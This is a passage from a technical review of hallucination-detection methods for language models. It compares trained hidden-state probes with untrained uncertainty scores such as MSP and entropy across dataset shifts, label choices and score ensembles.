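Srey and colleagues also varied the number of labelled answers for Qwen-3-8B. Performance became useful at about 128 to 256 labels and improved only modestly after that. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar curve for a probe on features borrowed from statistical physics. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on HaluEval with 100 labels and 0.86 with the full training set.

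AUROC rose more steeply with added labels for longer text. When Srey and colleagues trained hidden-state probes on single claims from biographies written by Qwen, AUROC was 0.648 with 64 labels, 0.724 with 128 and 0.782 with 256. It was still rising quickly at 256, so more labels would probably have helped.

These results weaken the argument that learned detectors need far more data than theory-inspired ones. An ordinary linear probe works with about as many labels as PCIB, which used 200, a number Bhatt presented as a benefit of its theory. The argument holds for end-to-end detectors such as Lynx, which was trained on 2,400 examples. An untrained signal also has an advantage when a developer has no labels or very few examples of errors. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 200 randomly chosen answers contain only about ten errors for the probe to learn from.

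### One direction does most of the work

The parameter count suggested that a probe with 4,097 parameters would badly overfit 200 labels. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a reason why it often does not. They gave three models of about seven billion parameters prepared correct and incorrect answers from three datasets and recorded the hidden states. They then subtracted the average state for correct answers from the average for incorrect ones:

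$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}.$$

Ranking answers by how far their hidden states lie along $\delta$ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a strong L2 penalty, reached 0.952. None of twelve more complicated methods beat it, and a neural network with 256 hidden units scored within 0.002 of it in every test, so the signal that separates wrong answers from correct ones in these datasets is evidently mostly linear.

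Removing $\delta$ from the hidden states gives both classes the same average, so the best-fitting logistic regression assigns every feature a weight of zero. A linear probe was therefore bound to fail, and the drop in AUROC to 0.499 doesn't show that the signal depends on that one direction, although the paper presents it as evidence of this. The other directions still matter, because they account for the rise from 0.834 to 0.952. For example, the topic of a question might shift the hidden state along $\delta$ and also along a second direction. The second direction can't separate right from wrong answers on its own, but the probe can use it to estimate the effect of the topic and subtract it.

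This would explain the label curves. A few dozen examples are enough to roughly estimate the difference between two averages, but learning how thousands of directions vary together takes many more. Consistent with this, a method restricted to three components, built around the mean difference, did better than the full probe with up to 200 labels and worse with 500 or more.

The title overstates what the experiment shows, because the models only read answers that someone else had written. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B had written itself, AUROC was 0.477. The direction also differed between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 (close to perpendicular), compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, but differences in writing style between datasets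 would produce the same pattern, since both halves of TruthfulQA come from the same source.

*PARALLAX* gives a reason to take style seriously. On HaluEval's question-answering data, comparing the wording of wrong and reference answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A hidden-state probe scored 0.96 on the prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Lee and colleagues tested whether answer length could explain their results. Length reached at most 0.61, but it is only one aspect of style.

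### New datasets and new tasks

If each dataset has its own direction, a probe trained on one dataset should be less accurate on another. Srey and colleagues trained and tested probes on different datasets, and the next table gives the average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B.

| Feature | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state, mean over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
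| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention, plus mean token probability | 0.778 | 0.567 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Top-$m$ probabilities at every layer | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Top-$m$ probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Raw features still performed best when the task stayed the same, for example when the probe moved from trivia to science questions. When the task changed, performance fell almost to chance with the lookback ratio but dropped very little with internal variance.

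Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed features transfer better. Their results support this strongly only for internal variance and, less reliably, for its covariance component, which scored 0.661 on new tasks. The score for the ten top-$m$ probabilities dropped slightly less on new tasks than the score for the mean hidden state, but was still lower. So reducing the number of inputs is not enough to make a probe transfer. With Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their lead, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably.

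Entropy scored below 0.5 because probes often learned the wrong direction from the training dataset, so training made this theory-inspired signal worse.

Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with larger classifiers. On familiar data, these improved results for weak features but helped strong ones little. On new data, they usually did worse than the linear probe. In the biography experiment with 128 labels, a small neural network scored 0.737 on biographies, compared with 0.724 for the linear probe, but only 0.572 on eight other kinds of text, where the linear probe scored 0.608. Larger classifiers can still help with other tasks. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a neural network was better than a linear probe at marking individual unsupported tokens in long texts.

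### Claims from open-ended text

The hardest test applied probes trained only on short benchmark answers, about 7,000 in all, to claims in free-form writing. Three models wrote texts about 500 subjects, including people, artworks, cities and films. Gemini split each text into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled them. The table gives average AUROCs over eight domains.

| Detector | Training labels | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
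|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | None | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Energy | None | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | None | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Top-$m$ probabilities at every layer | Benchmarks | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Internal variance | Benchmarks | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average of three internal-variance probes | Benchmarks | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Lookback ratio | Benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
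| Hidden state, last token and layer | Benchmarks | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |

Energy, an untrained score computed from the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities, came first for Gemma. The top-$m$ probabilities at every layer came first for Qwen, and the average of three internal-variance probes came first for Llama. The standard errors are about one point, so most of the gaps near the top could be noise.

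Plain entropy was within about two points of the top score for every model. It also matched or beat the internal-variance probe each time, although entropy is one of that probe's three inputs. Training the probe on seven thousand labelled benchmark answers therefore gave no improvement over a formula that needs no labels. Srey and colleagues recommend that developers without labels from their own setting start with benchmark-trained probes, but on this evidence entropy is at least as good a starting point.

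Some combinations failed completely. The lookback ratio averaged 0.486 for Gemma and fell to 0.439 on Gemma's claims about events. The raw hidden state was among the best features on benchmarks but one of the worst here for every model.

Labels from the target setting helped much more than benchmark labels. On Qwen's biographies, the hidden-state probe with 256 labelled claims scored 0.782, compared with 0.669 for entropy. On a second set of biographies it scored only 0.647, although the prompts were almost identical. This drop may not be entirely due to the probe. The judge had reference texts only for the first set, and it accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in that set and 67% in the second. The people in the two sets also differed, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the labelling.

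A probe can also use the internal states of a model other than the one that wrote the text. When the smaller Qwen3-4B processed the claims from Qwen-3-8B, a combination of three benchmark-trained probes reached 0.694, slightly above the best result for Qwen in the table. This could help developers who cannot access the internal states of the model they use.

### When the labels favour a detector

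All these comparisons depend on the correctness labels, which researchers often assign automatically by comparing words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then combines the shares of the two texts that it covers. If the sequence has $k$ words and the texts have $n$ and $r$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2k}{n + r}.$$

For the *Middlemarch* question, the reference is "George Eliot". The eight-word answer "The novel Middlemarch was written by George Eliot" has a ROUGE-L score of 0.40, which counts as right with a threshold of 0.3 but wrong with a threshold of 0.5. Both thresholds are common. The incorrect answer "George Orwell" scores 0.50. Srey and colleagues compared ROUGE-L labels, using the 0.5 threshold, with human labels for 100 answers from each factual dataset. The two agreed on 85% of TriviaQA answers, 95%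 of PopQA answers and only 55% of SciQ answers. The language-model judge agreed with the human labels on 94% to 98% of answers.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when labelling errors matter most. If the errors are unrelated to a detector's scores, they only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of outputs labelled wrong that are really right, and $b$ the share labelled right that are really wrong. Then

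$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The gap between AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every detector, so their ranking does not change.

The ranking can change if the labels and the detector share a bias. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and MSP falls as an answer gets longer, so flagging long answers that are actually correct raises MSP's measured score. An extreme case is a detector that measures only length and cannot find errors. If 40% of the answers labelled wrong are correct but longer than all the others, its measured AUROC is at least 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

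Santilli and colleagues found this effect when they tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers. Length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or a comparison of text embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human annotators in a check of 450 answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested the same detectors on the same answers with two sets of correctness labels, one from ROUGE and one from a judge. On questions people had typed into Google, Mistral-7B's perplexity, which is based on average surprisal, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with judge labels. This is a 31% drop, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and moved from fourth to first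 among the six methods.

Length remained useful in this study even with judge labels. For Mistral, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. In the tests of Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, length ranked last. The results may differ because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and refusals are usually longer than short factual answers. Wrong answers may also be longer in some settings, which would make length a legitimate signal there, but a change of prompt could remove it.

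Length could also have influenced the ranking of the 19 features, despite the better labels. When a model writes the first token of an answer, it has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so every head's lookback ratio is exactly 1. Averaging over the answer gives this first value more weight in short answers than in long ones, so the feature partly encodes length. That might help explain why the feature did so well within a task and so badly when the answer format changed. Srey and colleagues asked for concise answers, which limits the variation in length, but they did not include length as a separate feature.

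## Two thousand probes against one untrained score on new data

On open-ended text, plain entropy did as well as probes trained on seven thousand labelled benchmark answers. Stacey and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of this kind, training more than 2,000 probes on data that differed from the test data to varying degrees. Their main untrained baseline was MSP. On short answers, MSP beat almost every trained detector when the training and test data came from different sources. On long answers, neither approach worked.

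### Five sources of training data

Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test set fixed and changes what the probe learns from. For probes tested on SciQ, the five settings are:

| Setting | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 from SciQ |
| Nine other datasets | 200 each from six question sets and three summarisation sets |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of health questions |
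| Three datasets, different task | 600 each from three summarisation sets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of summarised chats |

The methods were tested on six datasets. Answers average about two words in SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), and 21 to 54 words in PubMedQA (biomedical questions), XSum and CNN/DailyMail (both news summaries). The two main models are Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For correctness labels, Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a small model's estimate of how well an output agrees with the reference answer. Its scores range from 0 to 1, which is one reason they measured performance with PRR.

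### Short answers

The table gives PRRs for Llama, averaged over the three short-answer test sets.

| Detector | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Three, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Small transformer on attention and token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
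| Lookback ratio | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance with MSP | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both probes use the SAPLMA network. The middle-layer version beats MSP by 0.06 on familiar data but trails it by at least 0.11 on unfamiliar data. With Gemma, MSP scores 0.64, and the same probe trails it even on familiar data, scoring 0.58 there and between 0.11 and 0.35 on unfamiliar data. Only one of the existing trained detectors beats MSP on unfamiliar data. That detector incorporates MSP, and it leads by 0.02, only for Llama and only in the mildest shift.

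MSP's row is constant because the test answers never change and MSP involves no training. Its PRR for Llama still varied across the three test sets, from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA.

The five settings also aren't neatly ordered by difficulty. Training on health questions gave worse results than training on summaries, although health questions are nominally the same task as the test. MedQUAD's answers are long explanations, so a probe trained on them may work poorly on two-word answers. Some of the difference could be chance, because the main results come from a single random seed. Stacey and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five seeds on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. With different-task training, the middle-layer probe averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.30 from the original seed. The published scores may therefore slightly overstate this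 probe's performance.

A more serious worry is that the labels favour MSP. Perplexity uses the same token probabilities as MSP but adjusts for length, and on SciQ it scored only 0.20 for Llama, compared with 0.58 for MSP. Much of MSP's success on SciQ must therefore come from length, which matters if AlignScore marks down longer correct answers. Srey and colleagues give some reason to doubt AlignScore's labels on SciQ. With a cut-off of 0.5, it matched human labels on only 60% of SciQ answers, compared with 87% of TriviaQA answers. The overall result still holds without SciQ. On the other two datasets, perplexity and MSP are tied for Llama, and MSP averages 0.57, while the middle-layer probe scores between 0.25 and 0.40 on unfamiliar data.

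Research on image classifiers had already produced a similar result. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared learned and untrained confidence scores on corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and entirely new classes. No method beat the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel across all three, although some did better on new classes. ConfidNet, a network trained to predict the probability of the true class, did much worse than the baseline on wildlife photographs containing unfamiliar subclasses. Averaged over all cut-offs, the error rate among accepted images was 14.4% with ConfidNet and 7.0% with the baseline. Later work on language models has often left out this comparison. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 13 papers that tested probes on unfamiliar data, and six had no strong untrained baseline.

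### Long answers

On long answers, the middle-layer probe learns something from familiar data but loses nearly all of it elsewhere.

| Model and detector | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Llama, MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
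| Gemma, MSP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Other untrained scores did little better. Stacey and colleagues tested nine, including semantic entropy, and the best averaged 0.10 for Llama and 0.07 for Gemma. In this comparison, a probe is the better choice for a developer with labels from the right dataset, and no detector is of much use without those labels.

More training data of a different kind didn't help either. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe together on 10,000 examples, with labels for individual names and other entities. Their detector scored −0.02 on ProbeDrift's long answers, but the test was a poor fit for it because Stacey and colleagues treated each whole answer as one entity.

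Part of the failure comes from the labels. In PubMedQA, some of Llama's answers are a bare "yes" or "no", and these get low AlignScores. A detector can therefore improve its results by flagging answers that lack an explanation, whether or not they are correct. Stacey and colleagues found that separating bare answers from longer ones was not enough to do well on this dataset.

### The signal changes direction

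Stacey and colleagues argue that when a probe fails on new data, the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but it lies in a different direction. Linear probes work when trained and tested on the same dataset, but fail when trained on one and tested on another.

To illustrate this, they used partial least squares, a method that finds the directions in the hidden states most closely related to a target, here the AlignScore. They learned two directions from each training set and tested how well the resulting predictions ranked unseen answers. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation with AlignScore was 0.54 when the directions came from TriviaQA and 0.27 when they came from summaries. The same switch lowered the correlation on PubMedQA from 0.35 to −0.09. The directions learned from summaries had a correlation of 0.55 on their own training data, so the method had found a real pattern,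 but it didn't carry over to the other two datasets.

A simplified model shows how much the angle matters. Suppose errors shift the average hidden state by $\delta_{\text{train}}$ in the training data and $\delta_{\text{test}}$ in the test data, and that hidden states otherwise vary equally in every direction, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a probe ranks answers along $\delta_{\text{train}}$, its AUROC on the test data is

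$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert \delta_{\text{test}} \rVert \cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two shifts and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the test shift be 1.5 standard deviations long. The AUROC is then 0.86 if the directions coincide, 0.70 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.50 at a right angle. With a cosine of 0.12, the average that Lee and colleagues found between datasets, it is 0.55. Beyond a right angle the probe ranks correct answers as more suspect than errors, which would explain why some PRRs in ProbeDrift are negative.

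Mixing many training datasets should help by averaging out directions that matter in only one of them. But if models do well on some datasets and badly on others, a probe can use a shortcut, predicting correctness by recognising which dataset an answer came from. This doesn't help within a single test set. The PubMedQA results fit this explanation. Directions learned from the nine other datasets had a correlation of 0.62 on their training data, higher than the 0.38 for directions learned from PubMedQA itself, but −0.07 on the PubMedQA test. Stacey and colleagues did not test for the shortcut directly.

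### Layers, tokens and labels

Some choices have little effect on familiar data but a large effect on new data. Stacey and colleagues examined these choices with a smaller version of the benchmark, which tests on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

The clearest example is the choice of layer. Across six models, probes on familiar data averaged 0.59 at the middle layer and 0.55 at the final layer. When the probes were trained on a different task from the one they were tested on, those averages were 0.20 and 0.05. Very early layers also did badly. The final layer may do worse because it mainly prepares the next token, so its contents depend more on the format of the answer. In some cases, such as Qwen-2.5-3B, layers after the middle worked better.

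Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last token, also helped. It raised the six-model average from 0.57 to 0.59 on familiar data and from 0.08 to 0.20 after training on a different task. With nine other training datasets, the two methods tied at 0.27. For Llama and Gemma, a random token from the answer was about as robust as the last one, so the last token apparently has no special value for transfer.

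Changing the network made less difference. Adding or removing layers had little effect, and a linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26 on a different task, compared with 0.25 for SAPLMA. A linear regression solved in closed form scored only 0.05, or 0.11 with an L2 penalty. Gradient descent may act as extra regularisation because it stops before reaching the exact best fit. More labels gave no reliable improvement. Doubling the training set lowered the middle-layer probe's score on a different task from 0.30 to 0.17, and quadrupling it raised the score to 0.32.

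The labels used for testing matter more than these choices would suggest. The middle-layer probe held up better when GPT-5 graded the answers, even though the probe was still trained on AlignScore labels.

| Llama, middle-layer probe | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
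| Short answers, GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Long answers, AlignScore | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long answers, GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Most of the improvement on short answers comes from SciQ, the dataset where AlignScore is least reliable. The probe trained on three summarisation sets scored 0.35 on SciQ with AlignScore labels and 0.63 with GPT-5 labels. On TriviaQA, its score rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. Some of the apparent fragility of probes therefore comes from the labels. Stacey and colleagues did not rescore MSP with GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain.

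On long answers, the choice of labels can reverse the conclusion. When GPT-5 graded the test, probes trained on its PubMedQA grades scored 0.69 and probes trained on summaries scored 0.46. When AlignScore graded it, the same probes scored −0.08 and 0.13. The two sets of grades evidently differ on which long answers are bad. In a small check on 50 pairs of XSum summaries, GPT-5's grades matched human preferences somewhat better than AlignScore's did (0.52 against 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. GPT-5's labels are probably the better guide, in which case probes retain more of their signal on long answers than the main results suggest.

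### Switching to MSP on unfamiliar data

If a probe is better on familiar data and MSP is better elsewhere, a detector could choose between them for each answer. For short answers, one earlier hybrid makes this choice backwards, using MSP alone when an answer resembles the training data and adding the trained signal when it does not. Stacey and colleagues reversed this in their Hybrid Back-Off (HBO) method.

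HBO first computes the Mahalanobis distance between the test answer's hidden state and the training data. It ranks this distance among those of the $N$ training examples and divides the rank by $N + 1$, giving a number $R$ near 0 for a very typical answer and near 1 for a very unusual one. The weight on MSP is

$$W_{\text{MSP}} = \min(1,\; R + 0.5),$$

and the middle-layer probe gets the rest. HBO replaces both scores with their ranks in the test set before combining them, since a probe's output and a log-probability are on different scales. For example, an answer with $R = 0.2$ gets 70% of its score from MSP and 30% from the probe. An answer more unusual than half the training set gets its score from MSP alone.

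On short answers, HBO combined the strengths of the two signals fairly well:

| Model and detector | Same dataset | Nine others | The three larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama, probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Llama, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, HBO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11–0.30 |
| Gemma, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

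Under the larger shifts, HBO matches MSP because it gives the probe almost no weight. This makes HBO safe, but no better than the untrained score. The probe also has little influence on familiar data. If test answers are distributed like the training data, $R$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probe's average weight is only 12.5%. Even this small contribution raised Llama's score from 0.57 to 0.66, so the probe and MSP must catch partly different errors.

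Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of HBO, but the results are almost the same without SciQ. HBO ranks scores within the test set, which requires a batch of answers, so software that handles one answer at a time would need a stored reference set. HBO also relies on MSP working. On long answers, MSP is at chance level but still gets most of the weight, and HBO's PRR for Llama on familiar data is 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone.

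### Medical questions in four styles

Probes look stronger in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), which changed one aspect of the data at a time. The study started with 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, an abbreviated clinical note and casual internet language. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters received each version, followed by a request to say "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the textbook versions.

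On new textbook questions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. Changing the style lowered it by 0.095 on average, with clinical notes causing the largest drop, and testing on medical specialties absent from the training data lowered it by 0.031. Moving to another exam lowered it more, by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, where the probes scored only 0.52 to 0.60.

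Mishra and colleagues investigated why MedMCQA was so hard. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format left AUROC almost unchanged (0.559 against 0.561), so the format was not the cause. The drop in AUROC was also larger than the effects of style and specialty combined. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong options were written, but they did not test this. Distance from the training data predicted failure poorly. Questions from a public health forum differed more from MedQA in surface wording than either exam did, yet the probes still scored 0.68 and 0.70 on the two larger models. This casts some doubt on HBO, which uses distance to judge when a probe is unreliable, although HBO measures distance between hidden states rather than wording.

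The probes beat token entropy by 13 to 31 points of AUROC across the styles, but this is weaker evidence for learned detectors than the gap suggests, because entropy was poorly suited to this test. The models were judging answers that someone else had supplied. A firm "No" to a wrong answer has the same low entropy as a firm "Yes" to a correct one, so entropy doesn't show which verdict the model gave. In ProbeDrift, by contrast, MSP scored answers that the model had written itself.

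A better untrained comparison is P(True), which in this study is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The probe led by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models, tied on Llama-3-8B and came within 0.01 of P(True) on Qwen2.5-7B. On the two larger models, P(True) also dropped less than the probe when the style changed. Mishra and colleagues say the probe is still faster because it needs only one pass and no generated text, but this advantage is small, since the same pass also produces the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the first reply token. For the larger models, training a probe on 800 question–answer pairs with correctness labels therefore gave almost no improvement over asking the model directly.

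The probes' scores were also poorly calibrated, which AUROC does not measure. For one model, the best cut-off for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A developer who set the cut-off on textbook questions could misjudge most clinical notes, even though the ranking remained fairly good. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341, and it was still 0.135 after Platt scaling, a standard correction that refits the scores to a small labelled sample.

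### Which trained features transfer

Among trained features, ProbeDrift recommends middle-layer hidden states, whereas Srey and colleagues found that the three-number internal-variance feature transferred best to new tasks. The results conflict less than the recommendations do, because neither study tested the feature the other preferred. Srey and colleagues tested the final layer, an average over all layers, and all layers joined together, but no single middle layer, and ProbeDrift did not test an internal-variance feature. The studies largely agree on the features they share, finding that final-layer states, the lookback ratio and Mahalanobis distance do poorly when the task changes.

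The studies also differ in what counts as a new task. Srey and colleagues moved a probe from factual questions to multiple choice, both of which had short answers, while ProbeDrift moved probes between summaries and answers of one or two words. Even a shift within the same task can mean going from trivia to science questions in one study and from long health explanations to trivia in the other. This probably explains why hidden states kept an AUROC of about 0.80 within a task for Srey and colleagues, while the PRR of ProbeDrift's best probe fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

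Differences in the classifiers are a less likely explanation. Srey and colleagues trained linear probes by gradient descent, and ProbeDrift found that such probes were about as robust as its neural networks. ProbeDrift may have underrated the lookback ratio in its main comparison by fitting its classifier in closed form, but the feature was still weak when tested with the same network as the others.

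The models could matter more. Srey and colleagues based their main transfer results on Qwen-3-8B, and a smaller Qwen model was the exception to ProbeDrift's middle-layer rule. The order of their own features changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B. The subject may also matter. Yeats and colleagues found that the best layer for their untrained geometric statistics depended more on the subject than on the statistic, so a layer chosen on trivia might be a poor choice for arithmetic.

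Running both features on the same splits would show which performs better. The difference may not matter much for short answers, since a trained feature would also have to beat MSP, and in ProbeDrift none beat it on unfamiliar data without including MSP itself.

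## Small classifiers trained on many uncertainty scores

A detector can combine many untrained scores instead of relying on MSP alone. This is a compromise, since the signals come from theory and labelled answers are used only to weight them. Because the classifier has about twenty inputs, all meant to measure confidence, it is less able to fit quirks of the training data.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tests this idea on four closed models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets covering short answers, long text and Python code. The combined detectors, called ensembles in the paper, almost always beat the best single score, but usually by only a few hundredths of AUROC.

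### How regression combines the scores

The ensembles draw on five families of scores:

| Family | Examples | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | MSP, lowest token probability, mean token entropy | None |
| Agreement between samples | Exact matches, semantic entropy, similarity of embeddings | 10 more answers |
| Mixtures of these two | Average token probability multiplied by similarity to the samples | 10 more answers |
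| Self-assessment | P(True), stated confidence | 1 more reply each |
| Claim graphs, for long text | Share of sampled texts that support a claim | 10 more texts, 21 calls to split and merge claims, and many entailment checks |

For code, two samples agree if a language model judges that they would produce the same output for every valid input. For long text, the detector scores each factual claim separately, and a typical response contains about 32 claims.

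Every score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. Logistic regression turns the scores $s_k$ into a probability of error:

$$p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma\Bigl(b - \sum_k w_k s_k\Bigr).$$

Suppose training produces an offset of 4 and weights of 3 for agreement, 2 for P(True) and 0.5 for average token probability. These numbers and the scores below are invented.

| Answer | Agreement | P(True) | Token probability | Chance of error |
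|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, samples disagree | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Wrong, repeated every time | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Right, repeated every time | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Semantic entropy misses an error when the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, because it measures only agreement. A classifier that also uses P(True) can catch the error, but only if the model's self-assessment is better than its answer.

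Chauhan and colleagues also tried a weighted average, a random forest and gradient boosting.

### Small gains in almost every setting

Each ensemble was trained on 70% of a dataset and tested on the rest, over 25 random splits. Four models and eight datasets, with the two code datasets merged into one, give 32 settings. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of them. The ensemble's advantage ranged from −0.01 to 0.07, with a median of about 0.02. It was largest for Gemini-2.5-Pro on OpenR1-Math, where AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.898.

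Chauhan and colleagues used the test results to pick the best single score, which makes it harder to beat, but they picked the best of the four ensembles the same way. Logistic regression alone, which they recommend as a default, beats the best single score in 25 settings, ties in 5 and loses in 2, according to their tables, which round to two decimals.

A developer can't know in advance which single score will be best. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on both mathematics datasets but 0.64 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where agreement between samples reached 0.82. Chauhan and colleagues argue that training an ensemble requires almost nothing extra, because finding the best single score for a new dataset also requires labels.

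### One or two hundred labels

Gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. They typically levelled off at 100 to 200 labels for the weighted average, 200 to 300 for logistic regression and 300 to 500 for the random forest. Srey and colleagues report similar numbers for ordinary hidden-state probes, so theory-inspired inputs don't clearly reduce the number of labels needed.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 uncertainty scores using 100 labeled examples and compared the results by prediction rejection ratio (PRR). With so few labels, fitted weights may be no better than equal ones.

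| Answers | Best single score | Equal weights | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Bakman and colleagues put the scores on a common scale before combining them. This step needs example answers but no correctness labels. Weighting the scores equally was clearly better than fitting a model to labels in one case and much worse in another. Labels seem to help most when some of the scores are poor, because the fitted model can ignore the poor ones.

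The fitting method also matters. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, an earlier study by two members of the same team (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), a tuned weighted average did well, but logistic regression did worse than most of the single scores it combined. They mention this in a footnote without explaining it. The 2026 study used cross-validation to choose the type and strength of regularisation, which may explain the improvement.

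### Better calibration, mostly from the labels

The best-calibrated ensemble in each setting had an ECE of 0.06 or less, and logistic regression alone had an ECE of at most 0.10. Single scores often had much higher ECEs. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4o-mini answered only 8% of questions correctly, its confidence based on mean token entropy had an ECE of 0.67.

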